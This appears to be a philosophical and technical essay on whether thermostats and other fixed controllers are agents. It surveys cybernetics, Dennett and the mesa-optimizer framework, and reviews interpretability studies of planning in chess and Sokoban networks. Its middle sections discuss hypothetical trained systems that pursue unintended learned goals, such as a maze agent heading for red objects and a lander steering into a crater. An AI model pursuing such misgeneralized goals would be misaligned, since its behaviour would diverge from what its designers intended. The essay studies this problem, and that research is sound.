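# Criteria that exclude fixed feedback controllers from agency: search, learning and policy adaptation

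## The thermostat and the question of where agency begins

In philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they find much the same idea in several fields. People are agents on any such account, and a falling stone presumably is not. The household thermostat is the standard difficult case. It senses a room's temperature and controls a heater to keep that temperature near a target, so it seems to meet the definition in a simple way. Yet many writers on agency want a definition that excludes it.

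Several criteria could exclude the thermostat from agency. An agent might have to search through options internally before it acts. A description of its goal might have to fit it better than a description of its mechanism. It might have to change how it acts if its actions began to have different effects, or learn from the consequences of what it does. Each of these is a threshold criterion, a condition that a system must meet to count as an agent. Readers may suspect that each was chosen because it excludes the thermostat. That suspicion is fair only if the criteria have no better support, and judging their support takes some knowledge of the thermostat itself.

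### How the device works

UC Santa Barbara's physics demonstration page *Bimetallic strip* explains the older mechanical thermostat. The sensor is a strip of two metals bonded face to face. Brass expands by 18 to 19 millionths of its length per degree Celsius and steel by about 11 to 12.5 millionths, so a strip made of the two bends as the temperature changes. In a thermostat the strip usually forms a coil. One end attaches to the lever the occupant uses to choose a temperature, called the set point. The other end sits near an electrical contact or carries a small mercury switch. When the room cools far enough below the set point, the strip touches the contact or tips the switch, the circuit closes, and the furnace runs. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the circuit opens. A short wire called the anticipator also warms the strip slightly while the furnace is running, so the furnace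 cuts out a little early and the room does not overshoot the set point. The early cutoff results from the wire's heat, though from outside it can look like foresight.

With T for the measured temperature and S for the set point, the switching rule takes two lines:

If T is below S, turn the heater on.
If T is at or above S, turn the heater off.

Engineers call this on/off or relay control. In practice, a noisy reading close to the set point would switch the heater rapidly on and off under this rule. The course notes *Relay Control* give a common remedy, a dead zone of width d on each side of the set point S. The heater comes on at S − d or below, goes off at S + d or above, and in between stays as it was. For home heating, d is typically 0.5 to 1 degree Fahrenheit. With a set point of 68 and a d of 1, the heater will be on at a reading of 68 if the room has been warming up from 66, and off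 if the room has been cooling down from 70. So the device has a memory, but only of whether the heater was last on or off.

A rule like this is a policy, or decision rule: it determines which action a system takes given what it has observed. If u stands for the heater's state (on or off) and t for the time step, the thermostat's policy π has the form

u(t) = π(T(t), S(t), u(t−1)).

A fixed feedback controller maps sensor readings to actions by a rule, π, that never changes. In a thermostat, the feedback runs through the room, since what the heater does now affects what the sensor registers later. Only π is fixed, while the heater goes on and off, the occupant turns the dial, and the one stored fact changes back and forth.

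### Purposes, beliefs and preferences

The case for taking such devices seriously is older than artificial intelligence. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defended the concept of purpose, which had fallen into disrepute because people associated it with causes that come after their effects. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict the positions of enemy aircraft. He regards the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics, a field concerned with complex systems.

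Rosenblueth and colleagues sort behaviour by a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. A clock's movement is orderly but not directed to any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random, so the purpose is not part of how the gun works. A torpedo that seeks its target has an intrinsic purpose because it uses negative feedback. The gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next, and signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise overshoot.

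The essay never mentions a thermostat, but a thermostat and its furnace fit the description well, with the difference between T and S as the gap, and would be among the simpler cases. Rosenblueth and colleagues then distinguish predictive behaviour, such as that of a cat running toward where the mouse is going to be, from that of an amoeba merely following a source. They can put cats and torpedoes on one scale because they consider only an object's output and its relation to the input, not its internal organisation.

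McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ascribed beliefs to a thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His thermostat turns the heat off one degree above its setting and on one degree below it. He gives it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on.

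McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs and goals to a thermostat to understand it, and that he defends doing so partly as a provocation. But he finds modest uses for it. Thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, while the three beliefs and the goal are the same for all of them. Talking about beliefs can also help with repairs. When McCarthy's own house became too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither was mistaken, and the cause turned out to be a stuck valve. McCarthy contrasts this system, which had no knowledge that its command had failed, with a more advanced one that would register such failures and adapt to them.

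The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea into a general theory. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examined systems whose behaviour people can explain by ascribing beliefs to them. *True Believers* (1981) then distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material constitution and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This strategy correctly predicts that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the desired temperature.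 Dennett claims that to be a believer is just to have behaviour that the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively.

Dennett does not count everything whose behaviour can be predicted from beliefs and desires as a believer. One could credit the lectern in his lecture room with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to remain there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. He excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would do nothing, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. He keeps the thermostat, but only as a degenerate case. It has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism with other attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it could also see shivering occupants, infer from geography that Winnipeg in December is cold, and choose and buy its own fuel, its states would gradually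 come to be about heat and this particular room, and Dennett finds no sharp line anywhere in that progression.

In the section *Agents Situated in Environments* of their artificial intelligence textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, and give a heater's thermostat as an example. The thermostat has preferences, such as keeping the room pleasant, although it arguably does not know that it has them. An agent's preferences are often those of its designer. Poole and Mackworth also treat purposiveness as a modelling assumption, which may suit a drug-sniffing dog and be pointless for a dog that is only part of the background. Their broad definition of an agent is convenient for readers who want to build things, since one scheme of inputs and outputs covers everything from a thermostat to society.

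The 1943 essay is about purpose, while McCarthy and Dennett are mostly concerned with belief. Someone could accept that a thermostat has a purpose in the feedback sense and still deny that it is an agent.

### Why others want a higher threshold

The main complaint about the broad usage is that it makes the word "agent" convey very little. If every regulator is an agent, so are the oven, the refrigerator and the float valve in a toilet cistern, and the word may no longer distinguish the systems whose goals we need to know to predict their behavior. The two-line rule is enough to predict the thermostat, and someone who knows it learns nothing more from hearing that the device wants the room at 68 degrees.

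Dennett gives an example that shows how people differ from thermostats. A woman answers the telephone, and anyone who overhears her half of the conversation can tell that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. The listener can then predict that a car will soon pull up and that two people will get out with a bottle. A physicist working from particles would have to calculate every near-collision on the road to make the same prediction.

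Loose talk of goals can also apply to far more than regulators because, as Abel and colleagues point out, every system with outputs can be described as goal-directed. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees would then have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock would have the goal of rolling down the hill. Separating meaningful goals from these requires a further principle.

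But need is an unreliable basis for such a principle because it varies with the observer. Dennett credits this objection to Robert Nozick. Martians might be so clever that they could understand human beings as easily as engineers understand simple thermostats. They could predict the stock market particle by particle, without referring to beliefs. If agents are the things whose goals an observer needs to know, then for these Martians there are no agents on Earth. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors by indefinitely many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market would carry on in the same way after any of them. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it. Dennett's reply therefore allows a higher threshold for agency to be based on patterns in the system's behaviour instead of on the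 observer's ignorance.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that explanations by thoughts and wants are legitimate only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Now suppose that an animal responds to many different cues with many different movements. The situations share only that each is, or closely resembles, one in which the animal can do something to get food, and the movements share only that they tend to get it. The notion of getting food then unifies these episodes in a way that no description of stimuli and muscles could. Bennett allows that this is a matter of degree, but thinks that some things,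 such as the thermostat, do not qualify at all.

McCarthy's observation about the class of thermostats is a partial answer to Bennett. The description "keeps the room OK" unifies a range of devices that measure temperature in different ways, which gives an engineer who compares designs a reason to talk about goals. But it doesn't meet Bennett's demand for unity within the behaviour of a single device.

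### What a criterion can appeal to

Any criterion for agency has to depend on some fact about a system: what happens inside it, how it behaves, or how it would behave if the world were different.

Two thermostats could switch a heater at exactly the same moments even if one contains a coiled strip and the other a small computer that forecasts the room's temperature with the heater on and off, then picks the option closer to the set point. A criterion about internal workings, such as the requirement for internal search, can distinguish them, but one based on their switching record alone cannot. The comparison between goal-based and mechanical descriptions relies on behaviour, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses only behaviour to calculate the probability that a system is an agent.

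Anyone can observe a system's behaviour, but only in a sample of circumstances. A commenter on *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this point about arguments for AI risk. A system may be predictable from its supposed goals in every situation so far, but the commenter argues that this alone is a poor reason to expect the same in situations unlike any of those. The commenter wants further evidence, such as details of the mechanism.

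A thermostat's rule already determines what it would do if the room were ten degrees colder, because a colder room is just another reading. It is harder to say whether the rule itself would change if the heater had some other effect on the room. Watching the device in an ordinary house will not settle this, because heaters there heat. The causal criterion, on which an agent's policy would change if its actions had different effects, depends on facts of this sort. Learning from consequences depends on them too, but it also requires a change inside the system. To say that past results produced that change is to say that other results would have produced a different one, or none.

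### Gerrymandered criteria

A criterion is gerrymandered if its only support is that it gives the wanted verdict on a chosen case. The word comes from politics, where a party may redraw a voting district so that its preferred candidate wins. Suppose a café owner wants to keep out a customer who always wears a red hat, and puts up a sign forbidding red hats. The owner has no other reason for the rule. A rule against shouting might also keep the man out, if he shouts, but the owner could defend it to people who had never met him.

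What prompted a criterion does not determine whether it is gerrymandered. A philosopher might think of internal search only because the thermostat was a counterexample to an earlier definition, but search might still matter for other reasons. We can test a criterion by seeing how much of the argument for it survives without the thermostat. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that each division in their classification singles out one feature arbitrarily because someone finds it interesting, and that many other classifications are possible. But they give reasons for choosing this one that do not depend on the existence of target-seeking torpedoes, including that it isolates predictive behaviour and applies to both machines and living organisms.

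## Internal search over options

One way to exclude an ordinary thermostat from agency is to require that agents compare options internally before they act. The thermostat compares a reading with a set point and applies its rule, but it never compares heating with not heating.

### What makes something an optimizer

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (such as outputs, plans or policies) for ones that score high on an objective function, a rule that gives every possibility a score. The system must itself represent this function explicitly. Later writers mostly argue about this version of the requirement.

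An optimizer needs a set of candidates, a scoring rule stored inside it, and a step that picks a candidate based on the scores. A thermostat has something close to the scoring rule, since the position of its lever records the set point. But it has no candidates to score, because it registers only how far the room is from the target now and doesn't predict how that would change if the heater came on.

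Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it physically runs, not by its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap, their example, reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water. They use "purpose" for what something else optimized a system to do, and "goal" for what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. By these definitions, a bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, and so does a thermostat.

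Their subject, though, is neural networks. Engineers choose a score, called the base objective, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters to improve that score. This algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. The network it produces usually isn't an optimizer, but training could produce a network that runs its own search, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and they call the objective its search uses the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent hidden inside it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still describes mesa-optimizers in much the same way, as models that search for a good answer by planning instead of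 memorizing one for every situation.

Evolution provides an analogy. It selected organisms for leaving descendants, and it produced humans, whose brains let them plan for other goals and who sometimes decide not to have children. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

### Why search might matter

The argument for singling out search starts from a concern about how networks will behave in conditions they were not trained for. Suppose engineers train an agent to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent then earns the same reward in training whether it aims for doors or for red objects. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate well but go to the red objects, which can be worse than not navigating at all.

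Hubinger and colleagues expect this sort of competence from a mesa-optimizer because it computes its actions directly from its mesa-objective. One of them expanded on this in a comment on Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a forum post responding to their work. The commenter suggested that a system that selects will still select something that scores well on its objective when given a very different input, while a controller is more likely to stop working altogether. The commenter had fairly low confidence in this, since a system might behave coherently across a very broad range of conditions without any selection. The commenter would have preferred a purely behavioural distinction, because behaviour causes the damage, but the group had not managed to find one.

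The paper makes a similar admission in a footnote. It assumes that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective. It calls this assumption reasonable, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

The definition helps with the problem of trivial goals, which Abel and colleagues illustrated with a broken thermostat and a rock. Hubinger and colleagues grant that arguably every system has a behavioural objective, meaning one that its behaviour appears to optimize. For a bottle cap, that may be just "do what a bottle cap does". A system that selects its outputs by their scores is more likely to have a behavioural objective worth knowing about.

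They also offer a toy model of when training would favour search. Suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which requires a completely different policy. The base optimizer has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve a set of possibilities. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that performs x bits of search whenever it runs. The rest goes into tuning the network's ready-made responses, and has to be spread over all N versions. The optimization that each version receives is then

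(P − f(x))/N + x,

and training will favour the x that makes this largest. The x at the end is not divided by N because the network does its searching after it has seen which version it is in. To try some numbers, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With two versions, the best x is 1, and search raises the total from 5,000 to 5,000.5, which is hardly worth the trouble. With 200 versions, the best x is 100, and the total doubles from 50 to 100.

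A thermostat's task is at the easy end of this scale because every room that is too cold needs the same response. A designer can work out that response once and build it in. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with simple rules, and contrast it with chess and Go, where the best programs of the time used search. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov doubts that training favours search even for harder tasks, because search uses computation and memory that could instead run a better policy.

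The toy model gives the search criterion some support unrelated to thermostats, because search is useful where situations vary too much for anyone to prepare an answer to each. But this is a reason to care about what search usually makes possible, and a device can search without gaining any of those abilities.

### A thermostat that searches

The computer in a forecasting thermostat could store just two lines about the room:

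Over the next 15 minutes, the room will warm by 2 degrees if the heater is on and cool by 2 degrees if it is off.

At each step the computer works out both forecasts and picks the option whose forecast is nearer the set point, or "off" if they tie. Let the set point be 68. At a reading of 67, "heat" leads to a forecast of 69, which misses by 1, and "off" leads to 65, which misses by 3, so the heater comes on. At a reading of 69 the misses are 3 and 1, and the heater stays off. With T for the reading and S for the set point, the device heats whenever

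|T + 2 − S| < |T − 2 − S|,

which is true exactly when T is below S. That is the ordinary thermostat's switching rule. A dead zone of width d on each side of the set point is no obstacle either. If the program adds a penalty of 2d to whichever option would change the heater's state, and resolves ties in favour of the change, the heater comes on at S − d and goes off at S + d. (This works for any d up to 2 degrees.)

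Under a literal reading of the 2019 definition, this device is an optimizer because it stores an objective and picks whichever of its two candidates, "heat" and "off", scores better. The ordinary thermostat is not an optimizer, although the two devices will always switch their heaters at the same moments. A defender of the definition can accept this, since the definition concerns internal structure. But search was supposed to matter because it would keep a system competent in unfamiliar conditions, and here it adds no competence. The two devices would do equally well or equally badly in a greenhouse or in a house with a dead furnace. The simple version without the dead zone doesn't even need accurate forecasts, since it would behave the same way if the computer stored 5 degrees instead of 2 in both lines.

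The search makes the device easier to alter. If an engineer adds a line about what a fan does to the room, the same program will choose the fan whenever its forecast temperature is closest to the set point, while the ordinary thermostat would need a new rule. If the stored figures become 3 degrees up and 1 degree down, the switching point moves to one degree below the set point. So the model affects the device's behavior, but a two-line rule can produce the same behavior for this task.

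If we count the options a system actually compares, a minimum high enough to exclude small thermostats would also exclude most human decisions, and it would still let in large thermostats. For example, a program that controls a heater with ten settings and plans an hour ahead in five-minute steps has 10¹² possible plans to choose from. In the paper's measure, this is a choice of about 40 bits, compared with one bit for the two-option thermostat, yet the program still only keeps a room warm. Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, suggests that people usually consider at most three or four alternatives when they decide something.

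We could instead require the options to be open-ended, so that the system can come up with some that nobody listed in advance. This suits people much better, since someone who considers three alternatives could have thought of countless others, but it would exclude chess programs, which choose only among legal moves and are among the clearest cases of search. The criterion would also no longer concern only the algorithm the system is running, because what a person could have thought of is a fact about how they would behave in other circumstances.

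### Selection and control

Demski thinks people use the word "optimizer" for two different things, which he calls selection and control. A selection process can produce a candidate, get a score for it and then try another, as a program does when it tests many settings for a neural network. Trying a bad candidate does no harm, because only the final output matters. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, can follow only one path. It cannot fly one route and then go back to try another, so the routes it did not take are only counterfactuals. Every turn also affects which turns are possible later.

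The 2019 definition covers selection but excludes control, and Demski doubts that this was the right choice. He considers a series of cases. Bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or actuators. Thermostats correct deviations through a feedback loop. Real ones store a target temperature, but more complicated devices of this kind might not represent their target in any one place. Plants are like very complex thermostats with no apparent stored target, yet they achieve complicated things in complicated environments. Guided missiles can use a simple model of the world to track a target and can calculate a course from formulae, probably without search, though he isn't sure how real missiles work. Chess programs are controllers in the sense that every move counts, but they choose each move by searching. He finds chess programs clearly agent-like, but thinks that things become agent-like earlier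 in the series.

The missile is a harder case for the search criterion than the thermostat. It has a model of its surroundings and a target represented in that model, but it would have no goal in the 2019 sense. If engineers replaced its formula with a program that compared a thousand courses and always chose the one the formula would have given, the missile would become an optimizer but still hit the same targets.

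The paper's author who commented on Demski's post endorsed the distinction but expected pure control to stop being enough as tasks became more complex. A rocket that had to identify a good target for itself and evade countermeasures would probably need search. The commenter was less sure about AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, programs that played complex video games well without any built-in search. They might have learned to search internally, though the commenter doubted it. Demski replied that all this was possible but extremely unclear, and asked whether a fairly complex algorithm such as the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for breaking a signal into frequencies, would count as search.

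In the same comment, the commenter, who is one of the paper's authors, also valued the restriction to selectors partly because it leaves room to talk about agents that are not optimizers. At least one author therefore did not treat search as a condition for agency, and anyone who uses it to exclude the thermostat is adding that condition.

Demski also tried to state the distinction more exactly, with limited success. He considered defining selection by perfect feedback on each option, but a chess program selects moves using only rough estimates of how good they are, and a thermostat with a perfect sensor is still a controller. He also considered defining it as a process where only the end result matters, but evolution seems to be selection and never reaches an end result. Finally, he considered, and liked, the idea that selection and control are two ways to analyse a system rather than two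 kinds of system. That would be awkward for a threshold criterion, which has to sort systems, because the same chess program can be a selector when we study its calculations and a controller when we study its results against a human opponent.

### Goals without search

Barnett argues that the definition of mesa-optimizers leaves out human beings, who are supposed to be the standard example. Most of what people do, such as walking around, looking for food or talking to others, relies mainly on heuristics and involves little explicit comparison of options. He sees little reason to think that even when people do compare a few alternatives, they score them against an explicit objective function stored in the brain.

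Commenters replied that some human optimization is surely explicit, such as planning how to get out of debt. One of them imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but otherwise spends her days reading and socializing. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on an escape plan for the other hour. If five layers of security each work 90% of the time, Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying locked up, while Alice or Bob will arrange for all five to fail at once. Bob is therefore much like Alice from a prison architect's point of view, even though he seldom searches. This is a good reply if the question is which systems are dangerous. It also makes the requirement for agency easier to meet, since a system would only have to search some of the time. But it does not settle whether Bob is still an agent during the hours when he isn't searching.

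In a follow-up post, *malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett describes a spacecraft whose learned behaviour involves no search. It is trained to land on a pad between two flags, and in training the pad is always red. It learns what amounts to a fixed rule. If the red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it swaps the two figures, and if it is directly below, it runs both at 35%. If the real pad is blue and there is a red crater nearby, the craft will guide itself competently into the crater.

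This lander is a fixed feedback controller, like a thermostat, and it fails in the same way as the maze agent that goes for red objects. So the kind of failure that made search seem important can happen without search. Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that simple examples like this certainly can be built, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seem to require optimization, though he was pretty uncertain. He may well be right, but that would make search a likely means to dangerous competence, which is a weaker claim than that search is a condition for having a goal.

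Several people in these discussions took positions between the two. A commenter on Barnett's first post distinguished systems that go wrong in any way, systems that go wrong in ways that justify calling them goal-directed, and systems that contain an explicit search, world model and utility function. Readers of the 2019 paper tended to worry about explicit search, and the commenter wanted them to worry about goal-directedness instead. One of the paper's authors agreed, and admitted to using "mesa-optimizer" loosely in that sense. Vladimir Mikulik, in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, recommends one of his later posts as a complement to the work he co-authored in 2019, partly because the post puts less emphasis on the mechanism of optimization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) likewise defines goal misgeneralization without the structural assumptions of Hubinger and colleagues.

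### Trees, tendrils and maps

Plants give another reason to doubt the search criterion. In *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint describes agents as devices whose behaviour depends on its own consequences in a way that moves the whole system toward a target in many environments. An autonomous car that simulates many plans and picks one is a powerful special case, and the two-option thermostat is a tiny version of it. But a tree grows less where something blocks the light, replaces lost limbs and redirects its roots when water moves. As far as we know, it does this without internal search, and Flint thinks no machine yet built can match its robustness.

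*The ground of optimization*, also by Flint, defines an optimizing system by behaviour alone, as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. This definition excludes the bottle cap without reference to search or any other algorithm, because a cap only keeps water where it already is and nothing brings back a drop that gets out. But a heated room with a working thermostat would pass, since it returns to about 68 degrees after someone has opened a window. Flint also counts a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. He does not claim that all optimizing systems are agents, and classes a tree as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent.

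Oliver Sourbut disputes the claim about plants. In *Deliberation Everywhere*, he divides deliberation into proposing options, promoting some over others, and acting on the result. A thermostat does not deliberate, because it adjusts without considering alternatives. A climbing plant deliberates in a weak way by sending out tendrils in various directions, testing them for support and light, and growing along the promising ones. If Sourbut is right, at least some plants search, but they search with their stems, and it is debatable whether that counts as internal search.

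John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* distinguishes searching the world from searching a model of it. Suppose you want to pick from a pile the heaviest rock that does not exceed a reference weight. You could search the world by comparing the rocks one at a time on a balance, keeping the best so far. Or you could weigh them all, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and search that model using the same procedure. Wentworth classifies thermostats, heat-seeking missiles and water flowing downhill as searching the world, and route planners and people making plans as searching a model.

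He also argues that the difference matters because maps generalize. You can weigh the rocks before you know what you'll need them for, then use the same spreadsheet to find the lightest one or a set with a certain total weight. Searching the world, however, needs fewer assumptions, and many feedback controllers work well even when our model of the system isn't quite right. On this account, the two-option thermostat is unimpressive because its map is useful for almost nothing beyond its one job. Commenters questioned how firm the division is, since a spreadsheet is also a physical thing in the world. One of them, drawing on Dennett, suggested that even the ordinary thermostat could be searching a map, though one so abstract that it omits almost everything.

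### What counts as search

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "search". Wentworth found that many people took it to mean listing whole plans and rejecting the bad ones. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he points out that people plan a trip to the grocery store differently. Someone with a full calendar first looks for a free slot, preferably late in the day so that the frozen food can go straight home, and only then picks a store near wherever they will be. Each constraint rules out a huge number of plans without anyone having to consider them. He therefore defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs, as something that takes a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Vendrov wrote in the comments that the post had moved him substantially toward expecting search to emerge in training.

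Wentworth's definition would exclude the two-option thermostat because it can handle only a narrow range of problems, which is a better reason than the number of its options. But the range is a matter of degree. A route-finding algorithm, one of Wentworth's examples of a search that can take on new targets, accepts any start and destination on its map, and a thermostat likewise accepts any temperature on its dial.

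Sourbut objected that the definition, which is based on the range of problems, also covers methods that compare nothing. For example, a computer can fit a line to any set of data points by solving an equation that gives the best line directly. He would reserve "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals against each other or otherwise evaluate them. But on his own analysis, a game-playing program that scores each of a fixed set of actions and takes the best one deliberates in a very basic way. By that standard the two-option thermostat does too, so his narrower definition still admits it.

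NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, conclude that we don't really know what search is. People disagree about whether even natural selection counts. Master chess players remember positions in chunks, such as a familiar group of pawns, and a player may look for threats to deal with before looking for moves. The candidates in such a search are threats rather than moves or plans, so a researcher who looked inside a network for a list of plans could miss it. The requirement that the objective be explicit is also hard to apply. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) presents a Sokoban-playing network as a real mesa-optimizer, even though the network's preference for shorter paths in this puzzle game is only implicit in how its planning unfolds.

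## Evidence of search inside trained networks

An ordinary thermostat can be opened and seen to compare no options. Trained networks are harder to inspect because their behaviour depends on millions of parameters that no engineer chose. A criterion based on internal search is of little use for these networks unless researchers can tell which of them search. Researchers have looked for search in networks that play chess, solve puzzles and write verse.

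Researchers mostly use two methods, probing and causal intervention. When a network processes an input, it computes arrays of numbers called activations. Probing means training a small classifier to read some fact from these activations, such as a move that a chess program will make later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although the task requires no planning. So researchers also make causal interventions, changing some of the activations to see whether the output changes.

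Both methods together can still fail to show that a network searches. A network might represent its next few moves and act on that representation without ever representing any other moves. Search also requires alternatives and an objective for comparing them.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combines a program that searches through possible continuations with a neural network that guides which moves to explore. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. Given a position, it produces a probability for every legal move in one forward pass, a single run through its 15 layers. Without the search program, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

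To find chess positions where rules of thumb would probably fail, Jenner and colleagues took puzzles with a single winning move and kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, which makes sense only because a black pawn has to capture it and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which the winning move was weaker, for instance by removing one piece. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, a technique called activation patching. If this makes the network's answer worse, the answer depended on information held at that square.

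Patching the square where the follow-up move lands (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the landing square of the first move also mattered, as expected. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe identified the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

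This is good evidence of look-ahead, since the network's choice of its current move depends on its representation of a later one. It is not yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and state that they did not test whether the network compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the follow-up square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. So the network seems to represent both lines at once and use both in choosing a move. But the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so disrupting one line would favor the other even if the network had evaluated them separately and compared them only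 in its final ranking of moves, which any network of this type produces. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far as the seventh, counting both players' moves, and concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Later work found that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played had it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. The tests from 2024 gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, so the look-ahead was working. But the late layers favoured safe moves, and most of the winning moves were sacrifices. When the researchers shifted the activations so that the opponent's threats counted for less,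 the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network ranked first, so a program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would nearly always have chosen correctly. On these positions, the network looks ahead but does not pick the move that scores best by its own estimate. The complete engine solves these puzzles if its search program has enough time.

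### Plans in a box-pushing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called DRC learns the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move does. Since 2019, researchers had suspected that it plans, partly because it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before moving.

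Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a trained network. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting under their influence. They trained probes to read from the network, for each square of the board, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

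To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added activation patterns, taken from the probes, that represented "never" along the short route and the first step of the long one. Depending on the layer, this made the network take the long route and solve the level in 90% to 99% of the player levels and 56% to 81% of the box levels. Random patterns of similar size had this effect in at most 34% of levels on average.

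These are plans that control action. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, and Bush and colleagues call it qualitative. It consists of examples in which the network starts to form an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further by tracing how such a network builds and drops plans. The network stores its plans in what the researchers call path channels, which are grids of activations laid over the board. A high value on a square means that a box there will go in that channel's direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread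 back along a failed route and erase it so another can replace it. In one level, when the researchers made the values at a wall positive, the planned route went through the wall.

The researchers also built a level with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, but each inhibited the other, and soon only the slightly stronger one remained. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Of the experiments described here, this one shows most directly that alternatives compete inside a network.

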